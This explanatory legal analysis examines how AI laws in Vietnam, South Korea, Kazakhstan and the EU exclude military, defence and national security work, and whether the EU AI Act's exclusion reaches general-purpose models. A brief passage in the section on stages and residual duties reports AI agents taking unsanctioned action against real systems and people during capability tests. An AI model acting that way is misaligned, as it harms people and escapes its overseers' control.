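# National security and military exclusions in AI governance instruments

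## What an exclusion does and how to read one

A national security exclusion is a provision that keeps military, defence, intelligence or similar work outside the scope of a law, treaty or policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Some instruments have no such provision but exclude this work by silence. For example, a law that places duties only on companies that sell AI does not cover an army that builds a model for itself.

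The wording matters because a bank and an intelligence agency can use the same AI model. The bank may use it to assess loan applications, and the agency may use it to sort intercepted messages. Most AI instruments cover the bank's use but not the agency's. It is less obvious whether they cover the training of the shared model, the tests its developer ran before release, or an accident inside the agency that could as easily have happened at the bank, and two exclusions that sound alike can lead to opposite results in these cases.

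### Models, systems and computing power

An AI model is made by training, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model turns inputs such as text or images into useful outputs. An AI system is a product built on one or more models, such as a chatbot, a loan-scoring tool, or a program that identifies vehicles in satellite images. Some laws treat the two separately, including the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), although its definition of a model as software for "specialized tasks" fits the most versatile models badly. The distinction affects exclusions because a clause that exempts a military system from a law does not obviously exempt the underlying model, which may also be used in many civilian products.

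A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time, together with their training, testing and internal use. Developers in the United States and China build most frontier models (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

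Several lawmakers separate frontier models from the rest by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute tracks capability only roughly, but a developer can count it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26. South Korea's safety duties also start at 10^26, but Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists two further conditions: the AI must use cutting-edge technology, and it must be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

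### Legal force and international review

How much an exclusion removes depends on how binding the instrument is. Regulators or courts can enforce binding law, so an exclusion from it removes an enforceable duty. Internal government guidance binds agencies because their superiors can order them to comply, but a later administration can withdraw it, and outsiders can seldom go to court over it. A political declaration records what governments intend and creates no legal obligation, so an exclusion from one has little legal effect, though it does show which subjects the signatories were unwilling to negotiate on.

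International review means that other states or an international body examine a state's or a developer's AI work under an agreed instrument. The lightest form is reporting, in which a government or company submits an account of what it has done. In peer review, other governments question and comment on that account. Supervision gives a standing body the power to demand information and order changes. Inspection goes furthest, because inspectors visit the site and check for themselves. Supervision by European Union bodies also counts as international review, but it is called supranational because the member states have given those bodies powers of their own.

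Although a national AI law provides none of this directly, its exclusions affect what other states can learn, because a government can share only what it has collected. Vietnam's AI law, for example, requires developers and providers to report serious incidents to the authorities through a national portal. The law does not cover incidents in purely military work, so the portal will have no record of them for Vietnam to share, even if the country later joins an international incident-reporting scheme.

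### Why governments leave security work out

Governments and their defenders usually cite secrecy to justify these exclusions. The news site VietNamNet attributes Vietnam's exclusion to the sensitivity of defence, security and cryptographic uses. Secrecy is a good reason to keep details out of a public register but a weaker reason to refuse all review, since reviewers with security clearance can examine classified work, and states without nuclear weapons have admitted international inspectors to their nuclear sites for decades.

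The broader argument for exclusions is sovereignty. Governments treat defence as central to what a state decides for itself, and no government wants its rivals (or, often, its allies) to learn where its systems fail. This argument applies to foreign review but has little bearing on a state's own AI law, because a parliament that regulates its own army doesn't give other states control over it or information about it.

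Some bodies also lack the power to regulate what they exclude. An international organisation can act only within the powers that its members gave it, and the EU's members kept national security for themselves. This largely explains an exclusion in EU law, but not the exclusions in Vietnam and South Korea, where the legislatures that wrote them could also have regulated the armed forces.

Finally, governments point out that separate law already exists for war. But states wrote that law for weapons and conduct in armed conflict, so it may not cover a general-purpose model that sorts intelligence reports in peacetime. An exclusion can also take effect before the law meant to fill the gap exists. South Korea's general AI law, including its exclusion, took effect on 22 January 2026. Five days later, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted a bill for a separate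 law on defence AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026).

### Five questions to ask of any exclusion

1. What triggers the exclusion: the purpose of the work, the actor that does it, the activity, or the type of system?
2. Must the security purpose be exclusive, or is a partial one enough?
3. Who decides whether the exclusion applies?
4. Which stages of a model's life does it cover, from research and training through testing to release and use?
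5. Which residual duties still bind the state or the developer after the exclusion has applied?

Recent national laws differ in what they exclude. In the government portal's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Article 1(2) excludes AI activities "dedicated solely to national defense, security, and cipher purposes", where "cipher" means cryptography. Whether an activity is excluded therefore depends on its purpose. The exclusion in South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, depends on purpose too, but it covers the AI itself rather than an activity.

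Kazakhstan's law uses an actor trigger, meaning that the exemption depends on who is acting. Article 13(2) frees "special state bodies", the Kazakh term for the security and intelligence services, from only two duties of other state bodies: giving the operator of a national AI platform access to their data, and assembling data libraries. The law's general provisions contain no defence exclusion. An actor trigger can also be very wide. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never became law, would have exempted governments, as Sun Gyoo Kang notes in a 2025 commentary on the Korean Act. The standard example of a trigger by type of system is the "national security system" of US law, a category of government information systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar functions.

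Who benefits from an exclusion depends on whether its trigger is the actor or the purpose. An actor trigger is easy to check, but it can exempt a spy agency's payroll software while leaving out the private contractor that builds the agency's models. A purpose trigger exempts the contractor but is harder for outsiders to verify.

Some laws mention national security to impose stricter rules on a system, not to exclude it. Vietnam's law places systems that could significantly harm national security in its high-risk class, which carries the strictest duties, and Kazakhstan's does much the same for systems whose failure could damage defence. Vietnam's law requires a conformity assessment before anyone puts into service a civilian system that might endanger national security, but does not require one for a system that works solely for national security.

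#### "Solely", "and" and "or"

"Solely" is the most important word in the Vietnamese and Korean exclusions because it keeps dual-use AI, which has both civilian and security uses, within each law's scope. Without it, a supplier could claim the exclusion for a product sold mostly to hospitals because it had one military customer.

The scope of the Korean clause is still unclear, because English versions of it differ. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, describes Article 4(2) as an exemption for systems "developed and deployed exclusively" for defence or security. Kang translates the same clause as AI "developed or used solely" for those purposes. Suppose a company builds a translation model for the general market and the army then uses a copy only on intercepted radio traffic. If the clause requires both exclusive development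 and exclusive use, the Act still covers the army's copy, because nobody developed it for defence. If either is enough, the copy is exempt. A summary in the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers only to AI "used solely" for defence or national security. This supports the wider exclusion, though the document is a press release and so is weak evidence of whether the clause means "and" or "or". It also cites the EU's exclusion as a precedent.

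#### Who decides

In South Korea, a presidential decree defines the scope of the exclusion. The science ministry's draft specified which defence and national security tasks qualify. Because the government sets these general categories in advance, an agency cannot simply declare a project to be security work during an inspection. This gives less protection if the list is broad.

A list is useful because security work overlaps with ordinary administration. The Act's definition of "high-impact AI", as translated in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes the analysis of faces and fingerprints for criminal investigations. The Act therefore covers that kind of police work. Border control is less clear. Before the Act existed, South Korea's Ministry of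 Justice gave companies immigration data to train face-recognition AI for airports, according to a report on AI in the country by the digital rights network APC (2025). About 20 people asked whether their data had been used in the training. The ministry refused to tell them, and a mediation committee dismissed their case because the ministry had by then destroyed the data. Officials could describe a similar project today as border security or as passenger processing, and it would be exempt from the Act only if the description they chose fit the decree.

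Vietnam's Article 1(2) names no authority to decide whether its exclusion applies. Under Article 10, providers classify their own systems by risk before use, so in practice a provider probably also makes the first judgement on whether the law applies. Self-judging clauses are the extreme case, in which the state that invokes the exclusion alone decides whether it applies, although international courts and panels have sometimes claimed a limited power to review that decision.

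#### Stages and residual duties

An exclusion that covers only use leaves the training and testing of a military model under the law. Vietnam's exclusion also covers those earlier stages. Article 1(1) defines AI activities as research, development, provision, deployment and use, and Article 1(2) excludes any of them that serves defence alone. The early stages matter for safety because things can go wrong before anyone deploys a model. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts in July 2026 of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. An agent being tested in a defence laboratory could do the same, and under an exclusion as wide as Vietnam's, the AI law would not require the laboratory to report the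 incident.

Vietnam's exclusion removes every duty under its AI law, leaving only those in other Vietnamese law. Kazakhstan's exclusion leaves nearly all duties in place. On the face of the text, a security service that owns an AI system must still manage its risks and update its risk assessment at least once a year. In South Korea, excluded AI is exempt from the rules on labelling and risk management and from on-site investigation by the science ministry. The government loses little in administrative fines, which are capped at 30 million won (about US$21,000), and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year. The loss of information is more serious, because developers of the largest models must otherwise send the ministry their risk assessment results.

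### How common these exclusions are

Vietnam, South Korea and Kazakhstan are a small sample, chosen for convenience. The broadest recent evidence comes from an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. The researchers read laws, guidance and strategies clause by clause and found that defence and national security carve-outs comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample". They did not count these carve-outs because they had excluded defence and national security from their data.

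They did so because their method for civilian fields does not work for defence. In civilian fields, they recorded a "confirmed absence" when a researcher had searched the official sources, an outside expert had checked the result, and nobody had found a rule. But governments often regulate military AI through unpublished instruments, and outsiders cannot tell a secret rule from no rule. The lack of a public rule for a ministry's AI is therefore poor evidence that the ministry has no rule, but it is also no evidence that the ministry has a good one.

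The study also gives some idea of how much regulation the exclusions remove. Only 22 per cent of the provisions the researchers recorded are in binding law, and they found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. In most of these jurisdictions, then, the exclusions exempt defence developers from little, because civilian developers have few binding duties. The exclusions will matter more as more civilian rules become binding, unless legislators revisit them at the same time.

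### Three test cases

Three invented cases make it possible to compare instruments that use different words. Their numbers are illustrative and describe no actual model.

- **Case A** is a commercial frontier model that a company trained with 3×10^26 operations and sells to the public, and also to a defence ministry.
- **Case B** is a defence-only version of that model, which someone makes with a further 6×10^24 operations of training.
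- **Case C** is a frontier model that a state trains, or has a contractor train, with 5×10^26 operations, and that nobody ever offers on a market.

Cases A and C are well above both the European and the Californian compute thresholds. Case B exceeds them only if the original training counts. The extra training is 2 per cent of the original and falls below both thresholds on its own, but together they total 3.06×10^26. South Korea's threshold refers to cumulative compute, which suggests that the original training counts there.

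Vietnam's law covers the training and civilian sales in Case A, because they serve more than defence, but excludes the ministry's own use if it is purely military. The Korean Act applies to the AI rather than to each activity, so it more naturally covers all of Case A, unless the ministry's installation counts as a separate system. Whether that system is excluded would then depend on the dispute between "and" and "or". Legislators wrote these exclusions for products like the one in Case B. Vietnam's law excludes the additional training and the military use in that case, but covers the original training. In South Korea, if the exclusion requires exclusive development, it is unclear whether a model built from a commercial one could ever qualify.

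The definition of Case C mentions no security purpose, although the case looks like the clearest candidate for exclusion. If a state trained such a model for both weather research and intelligence work, the word "solely" would keep the model inside both laws. The Korean duties might still not apply, because they fall on "AI business operators", and the Act covers government agencies only when they develop, provide or use AI in a business-related context. A government that builds a model for its own use and provides it to nobody may therefore be outside the Act without invoking national security.

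## The EU AI Act: when an AI system is excluded

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law in every EU member state. It bans a few uses of AI outright, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that police forces and employers use. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems for military, defence and national security work. It refers only to AI systems, so whether it also removes the Act's duties on general-purpose models is a separate question.

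### The three parts of Article 2(3)

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces Article 2 of the Act in full. The first part of paragraph 3 excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law" from the Act and preserves member states' powers over national security. This largely restates Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The protection also covers any company or other body to which a state entrusts national security work.

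The second part contains the main exclusion. The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether or not anyone has modified the system first and, here too, regardless of the type of entity.

The Act defines two of these three activities, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, or starting to use one's own system, for its "intended purpose", which is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical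 documentation. The provider's own documents therefore largely determine whether it has supplied a system for defence alone.

The words "where and in so far" make the exclusion apply to each activity separately, so the Act can cover a system when a company sells it but not when an army uses it. This wording avoids the South Korean dispute over "and" versus "or".

The third part concerns systems kept outside the EU. The Act normally covers foreign providers and users if the output of their system is used in the EU, so that European companies cannot avoid the law by outsourcing. Article 2(3) makes an exception when the output is used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, if a European defence ministry paid a company outside the EU to analyse satellite images on the company's own servers and send back reports, the Act would not apply to the software.

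The Act is less clear about whose security the exclusion covers. The official reasons for the exclusion concern the member states and the EU's common defence policy, but the wording of its second part has no such limit. On its face, that part would also cover an American unit using a targeting system at a base in Germany.

### Why defence and national security have separate justifications

Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles but not to override them. Recital 24, which covers security work, gives one justification for excluding defence and another for excluding national security (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

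The legislators based the defence exclusion on Article 4(2) TEU and on the special character of national and EU defence policy. That policy is governed by public international law, which they considered the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. For the national security exclusion, they also cited Article 4(2), along with the operational needs of security agencies and the national rules that already apply to them.

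The first justification appeals to the law of war, so it is weak for peacetime software. The second depends on national rules, which may be strong or weak. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, use the Netherlands as a favourable example. The Dutch intelligence services work under a 2017 law that requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithmic models. Arguably, these duties resemble the AI Act's own requirements for human oversight and accuracy, and the Dutch services need no second set. But the exclusion in Article 2(3) is not conditional on such a law, and it applies equally in a member state whose intelligence service has no rules on AI.

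### How the Commission applies the exclusion

The most detailed official reading is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published in February of that year. The guidelines are about the Act's bans, but paragraphs 22 to 28 interpret Article 2(3). They do not bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission also warns that its examples are indicative and that each case needs its own assessment. Put in order, its reasoning comes to four steps:

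1. Identify the purpose of the sale or use, whatever kind of body is involved.
2. Check that this purpose is military, defence or national security.
3. Check whether the system also serves any other purpose. If it does, the system falls within the Act.
4. Even then, treat any use for military, defence or national security purposes as outside the Act.

For the second step, the Commission uses the Court's definition of national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The Commission also cites the Court's rulings that road safety and the administration of justice are not matters of national security.

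Remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces, illustrates the third and fourth steps. A company that offers such a system for both policing and national security must make it comply with the Act, because it is a dual-use product. A private operator that uses a real-time version to gather intelligence on behalf of an intelligence agency is outside the Act, as the agency itself would be.

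In practice, the word "exclusively" restricts suppliers more than users. One civilian or police customer is enough to bring a supplier under the Act, but an intelligence agency that buys the same product can use it for intelligence work without the duties that other users have. It is less clear what the Act covers when one agency uses a single system for both counter-espionage and criminal investigations. "Exclusively" suggests that the Act covers everything the agency does with the system, whereas "in so far" suggests that it covers only the criminal investigations. The Commission's fourth step supports the narrower reading.

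#### Police, intelligence services and EU agencies

The Act's requirements differ greatly depending on whether a system is used for policing or for national security. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to "public security", and the Commission treats every law enforcement use as covered by the Act. Suppose cameras at a railway station compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The police may use them to find a suspect in a serious crime only in situations the Act lists. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and must notify the authorities of each use. If an intelligence service uses the same cameras to gather intelligence on a foreign spy network, none of these conditions applies.

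Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, cannot use the exclusion. The Commission states this without giving a reason, but the treaty reserves national security to the member states, and the Act expressly applies to EU bodies that provide or use AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, oversees the two agencies' AI systems in place of national regulators. A national border force that does similar work can try to present it as national security.

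A national regulator or the Commission can dispute a claim that a system is excluded, and the Court can overrule both. But a regulator must first know that the system exists, and the Act does not require providers to register excluded systems. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects practice to differ between member states and concludes that much will depend on what providers choose to build and sell.

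### When an excluded system moves to civilian work

A military AI system falls under the Act as soon as someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. Recital 24 gives civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement and public security purposes as examples. If an army lends its drone software for finding people to a civil protection agency, and the agency uses it to search for flood survivors, the Act covers the agency's use.

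The body that uses the system for the new purpose must then ensure that the system complies with the Act, unless it already does. The European Commission adds that someone must verify compliance before the new use begins. That could be difficult in an emergency, or for a police force that inherits a military product without the records of how its maker trained and tested it.

Constantino and van der Linden expect that a repurposed military system would usually count as high-risk, for example when used in a prison or during a riot. It would then need a CE marking, the label a provider uses to declare that a product meets EU requirements. They doubt that anyone can guarantee compliance. The Act has a mechanism that could help. A body that repurposes an existing system for a high-risk use can become its legal provider, and the original provider must then cooperate. Under the European Parliament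 and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, this cooperation includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for tests.

It is doubtful whether this duty binds a company that sold the system only to armed forces, since the Act did not apply to that sale. Even if it does, the company can avoid the duty by stating clearly, when it supplies the system, that nobody may convert it into a high-risk one, and a defence contractor has an incentive to do so.

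When an army adopts a civilian AI system, the Act does not cover the military use, but it still covers the civilian product.

### How the exclusion grew between 2021 and 2024

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained a much narrower exclusion, covering only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". An accompanying recital tied it to uses under the EU's common foreign and security policy. The exclusion did not mention national security. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) that seven other organisations endorsed, compares this text with what came next.

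The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, widened the exclusion. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, produced a compromise text that added national security to the exclusion for military purposes. By November 2022 the Council's draft also mentioned defence. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemptions to the wishes of "a number of Member States". The Council formally adopted its position on 6 December, and Pingen's summary in the legal journal *eucrim* lists national security, defence and military purposes among the position's exclusions.

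France was probably the most active of these governments. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) uses internal documents to describe how governments lobbied for more freedom to use AI for surveillance in public places, at borders and in predictive policing. Much of this lobbying concerned policing, which the Act still covers, so France's leading role in the campaign does not prove that it wrote Article 2(3).

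Negotiators from the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the clause in the last stage of their talks. According to Vogiatzoglou, the wording is almost identical to an exclusion that the member states tried to add to a proposed regulation on privacy in electronic communications in 2021. They had written that earlier exclusion in response to a defeat in court, to exempt private companies as well as public bodies when they carry out national security work.

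The final text also dropped the word "developed". Under the 2021 wording, a supplier could have argued that a system developed exclusively for an army stayed outside the Act permanently, even after a police force began to use it. The Slovenian text addressed this only in a recital. In the adopted version, the article ties the exclusion to particular sales and uses, so a system is no longer excluded because of the purpose for which it was developed.

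### The conflict with the EU Court's case law

On 6 October 2020, the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected governments' argument that Article 4(2) TEU placed certain surveillance laws beyond EU law because they served national security. It did so in two judgments: *Privacy International*, from the United Kingdom, and *La Quadrature du Net*, which combined cases from France and Belgium. According to the Court's summary, the laws made telecommunications companies pass users' traffic and location data to a public authority, or retain such data indiscriminately.

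The Court disagreed. It accepted that member states define their own essential security interests, but held that the "mere fact" that a national measure protects national security cannot "render EU law inapplicable". The EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications applied because the national laws placed duties on private companies. It would not have applied if a state had collected the data itself, without placing duties on companies.

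Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) departs from these rulings. The Court limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity, whereas the AI Act excludes the same work "regardless of the type of entity" doing it. A contractor that builds a surveillance system for an intelligence service is outside the Act, even though the Court treated private companies' involvement as a reason to apply EU law. In Vogiatzoglou's view, a future judgment could narrow the exclusion because the case law is part of EU primary law, which ranks above regulations such as the AI Act.

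There is a good defence of the clause. In 2020 the Court decided whether a state could escape an EU law that otherwise applied to it. It did not decide that EU legislators must regulate every security activity within their power. In Article 2(3), the Parliament and the Council set the limits of their own law, as legislatures routinely do. Constantino and van der Linden read the judgment as showing that the treaty "does not require" the exclusion, but an exclusion that the treaty does not require may still be lawful. The facts also differ, because the companies in the 2020 cases had to act against their own customers, while a defence contractor chooses to sell to the state.

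The defence seems stronger on whether the clause is valid, but Vogiatzoglou's argument has more force on how courts should read it. The EU's general data protection regulation and its directive on police data also exclude national security, and the Court reads those exclusions narrowly. A judge could take the same approach to "national security purposes" in the AI Act and reject a vague claim by a border force, without striking out any part of Article 2(3). The Court has continued to develop its definition of national security since 2020, in its rulings on road safety in 2021 and the administration of justice in 2023.

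The Commission seems to expect this kind of scrutiny rather than accept a government's word alone. In its guidelines, it quotes the *Privacy International* passage directly after the definition of national security.

The case law also matters for work that Article 2(3) does exclude. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply if an intelligence agency trains a system on personal data that an internet provider or a police force first collected. Those obligations are meaningful for surveillance systems but of little use for a system that plans cyberattacks or controls drones, where the main concern is whether the system works reliably and stays under control.

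### The dispute over "exclusively"

Civil society groups objected to the exclusion well before it was finalized. The ECNL paper's central claim is that nobody can determine in advance that a technology is exclusively for national security. Its example is Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally a national security product, but agencies allegedly also used and abused it in law enforcement.

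The final wording partly meets this objection. The Act applies to each new use of a system according to its purpose, so nobody has to make a permanent judgement about the technology. If a police force used spyware with AI components in a fraud investigation, the exclusion would not cover that use, however the seller had marketed the product. But this works only if someone outside the police finds out about the use, and the people under surveillance usually don't know about it.

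The groups also argued that the line between national security and policing is unclear in law and in practice. A developer will not build separate systems for drugs investigations and bomb threats. Vogiatzoglou explains why the Court's definitions do not solve this problem. The Court separates threats to national security from threats to public security mainly by how serious and specific they are. A serious threat that is present or foreseeable concerns national security, while the general and permanent risk of disorder or crime concerns public security. A judge can apply that test to a surveillance order after the event, but a company cannot apply it to a product before release because the same product will be used against both kinds of threat.

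The Commission treats anything done for law enforcement as covered by the Act. This works for an ordinary police force, but it gives less guidance on an intelligence service that passes leads to detectives, or on a joint counter-terrorism centre where intelligence officers and detectives use the same system.

ECNL's paper also warned that practices the Act bans as unacceptable could return on national security grounds. Nothing in the Act prevents this, because it follows directly from the exclusion. Member states can answer only that their own laws and courts restrain their agencies, and those restraints are stronger in some states than in others.

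The groups' remaining argument is practical. They describe the Act's requirements as very basic: systems should be accurate, robust and secure, and work as specified. Armed forces and intelligence services need this at least as much as a bank does. The Act already protects secrecy for the police by having their high-risk systems registered in a non-public section of the EU database. Legislators could have made a similar arrangement for security agencies to address possible objections about secrecy, while keeping the technical requirements.

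ECNL proposed an amendment that would have limited the military exclusion to operations by military forces under the common foreign and security policy. It would also have required each national security exemption to be necessary and proportionate, instead of allowing a blanket exemption, and EU law would have continued to apply wherever it already did. The legislators adopted neither change.

The final text of the Act settles some of the questions in ECNL's paper. ECNL had asked whether the Act would cover a company that developed a military product on its own initiative, with no government contract. It does not, provided the company markets the product only for military purposes. ECNL had also asked about an army that uses face and emotion recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission. Recital 24 puts humanitarian purposes within the Act but does not mention peacekeeping. Since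 most peacekeepers are soldiers and much of their work is protecting civilians, lawyers could argue that case either way.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, changed Article 2 but not its paragraph 3. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows changes to paragraphs 2 and 7 and a new paragraph 13. These amendments deal with AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, and with data protection.

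The exclusion applies to the whole Act, including later additions, so the amendments still affect which rules it removes. The European Parliament and Council added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Neither ban applies to a system supplied and used exclusively for national security, for example to make compromising images of a foreign official, although other laws may well forbid this.

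The Omnibus also widened the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI systems built on such a model when the same company or corporate group made both. An EU supervisor, instead of 27 national ones, therefore covers more of the leading developers' civilian products, but not the systems they sell exclusively for defence.

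### Cases A and B

The company in Case A might sell its model to both the public and the defence ministry as part of a finished product, such as an assistant that answers questions and writes code. The Act covers the public version, even if the ministry is also a customer. If the ministry buys the same product, that product is a dual-use system, and the company must meet whatever requirements apply to it. The AI Office would normally supervise the company's compliance, because the company made both the model and the assistant.

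Whether the Act covers the ministry's own use of the assistant depends on the task. It does not cover using the assistant to plan an operation or translate intercepted messages. If the ministry used it to rank applicants for civilian office jobs, the exclusion would probably not apply, because the purpose would be recruitment and the employer's status is irrelevant. An exclusion based on who uses the system would have exempted all three uses.

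The company might instead install a separate version on the ministry's servers, under a contract that permits only military use. It could then argue that this version is a different system, supplied exclusively for defence. Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers that serve both markets to end up with two versions, only one of which complies with the Act. Selling the compliant version to everyone may be cheaper, however, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that building systems only to escape the Act would be profitable.

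Case B is the defence-only version. If a company builds a finished system on this version and sells that system only to defence ministries for military work, Article 2(3) excludes both the sale and the use. The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so it covers the system even though the underlying model has a civilian origin. The amount of further training does not matter, because Article 2(3) contains no compute threshold.

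The exclusion would not cover any new civilian use. If the ministry lent the system to the national police to search seized phones, the police would have to ensure it complied with the Act before using it. If the company offered the system directly to police forces, the company would have that duty.

Vogiatzoglou's argument would make the most difference in Case B. If the Court limited the exclusion to purely governmental work, the company's sales to defence ministries could come under the Act, while an identical system that a ministry's own engineers built and used would remain outside it.

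## The EU AI Act: whether the exclusion reaches general-purpose models

The finished systems in Cases A and B both contain a general-purpose model, and the AI Act places separate duties on companies that supply such models. If the security exclusion covers only systems, a developer that sells to a defence ministry must still document its model, test it for serious risks and report accidents to the EU. If the exclusion also covers models, a developer could avoid these duties for a model it sells only for defence.

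The Act does not specify whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models. Its wording better supports the view that the duties attached to a model still apply when it is sold for defence use. In practice, the result often depends on two rules unrelated to defence: the duties start only when a model is placed on the EU market, and someone who modifies a model only slightly does not take them on.

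### The argument from the wording

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" and does not mention models, although other exclusions in the same article mention them (text on Mishcon de Reya's site).

| Provision | What it excludes | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(3), second and third parts | Exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | "AI systems" |
| Article 2(6) | Products made and used solely for scientific research | "AI systems or AI models" |
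| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before marketing or use | "AI systems or AI models" |
| Article 2(12) | Most free and open-source releases | "AI systems" |

The defence and national security exclusion was presumably not meant to cover AI models, because it mentions only "AI systems", while the same article twice says "AI systems or AI models" elsewhere. Similarly, Recital 24, on defence, mentions only systems, while Recital 25, on research, mentions both. The Act's treatment of open-source AI also supports this reading. Article 2(12) exempts only systems, so a separate provision relieves open-source models of some duties, unless they pose systemic risk, but the Act has no equivalent provision for defence models.

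The omission of models could be an oversight. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the governments that first widened the exclusion were working with a text that covered only systems. But negotiators settled Article 2(3) in the last stage of the talks, when they were also negotiating the rules on models, and they kept the word "systems".

The distinction between systems and models matters even when a ministry buys a single product. The European Commission's service desk for the Act says that an AI agent, a program that performs tasks with some independence, typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system because it has an interface. On the literal reading, an agent sold purely for defence would be exempt from the rules on systems, but the model inside it would still be subject to the rules on models. Recital 97 supports this reading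 because it provides that the rules on models still apply when a model is part of a system.

### The argument from national security powers

The first part of Article 2(3), which preserves the member states' powers over national security, is not limited to AI systems. A government could argue that this part protects a model built solely for its intelligence service, along with the company that built it. EU demands for access to that model, or orders to change it, would interfere with the service's choice of tools. It would also be odd for the Act to exclude a finished targeting system but regulate the model that runs it.

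This argument is much weaker for a model that the public can also buy. The company's duties then arise from its civilian sales and do not stop a ministry from buying or using the model. The EU Court's 2020 surveillance rulings support this view, since the Court refused to let national security cancel duties that EU law places on companies. The first part of Article 2(3) also protects only the member states. A developer could not rely on it for a version made for the United States military, but would not need to if that version never reached the EU.

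The European Commission has not resolved the point in its main guidance. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain at length who counts as a provider and when a model reaches the market, but do not discuss the military exclusion. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices interpret Article 2(3) as it applies to systems, and Vogiatzoglou's critique of the exclusion is also about systems. The most defensible reading is probably that the duties still apply to any model with ordinary customers in the EU, while a model made for one member state's security service could reasonably be excluded under the first part of Article 2(3).

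### When the model duties begin

The duties fall on the "provider" that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. "Placing on the market" means the same for models as for systems. The European Commission's examples include offering a model through a cloud service, as a download or inside a chatbot, and copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. A defence ministry might well want this last option for secret work.

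Foreign companies have the same duties and must appoint a representative in the EU. They can avoid the duties by staying off the EU market. If a foreign developer clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU, and a customer builds the model into an EU product anyway, the Commission treats the customer as the provider.

Some military models fall outside these rules because they are too specialised. As a rough test, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It excludes models trained only for a narrow task such as modelling physical systems, however much compute they used. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of protein-design models whose smallest version took 1.07×10^24 operations to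 train. The paper concludes that the family could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. Yet the family appears to avoid meaningful regulation under the Act because it does not work in human language. A model trained only to interpret sonar signals would probably fall outside the rules for the same reason, even if its maker did not invoke the national security exclusion.

#### The 10^25 threshold

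Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office. It must also inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are exemptions for some open-source models.

Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The provider must then also:

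- evaluate the model
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents
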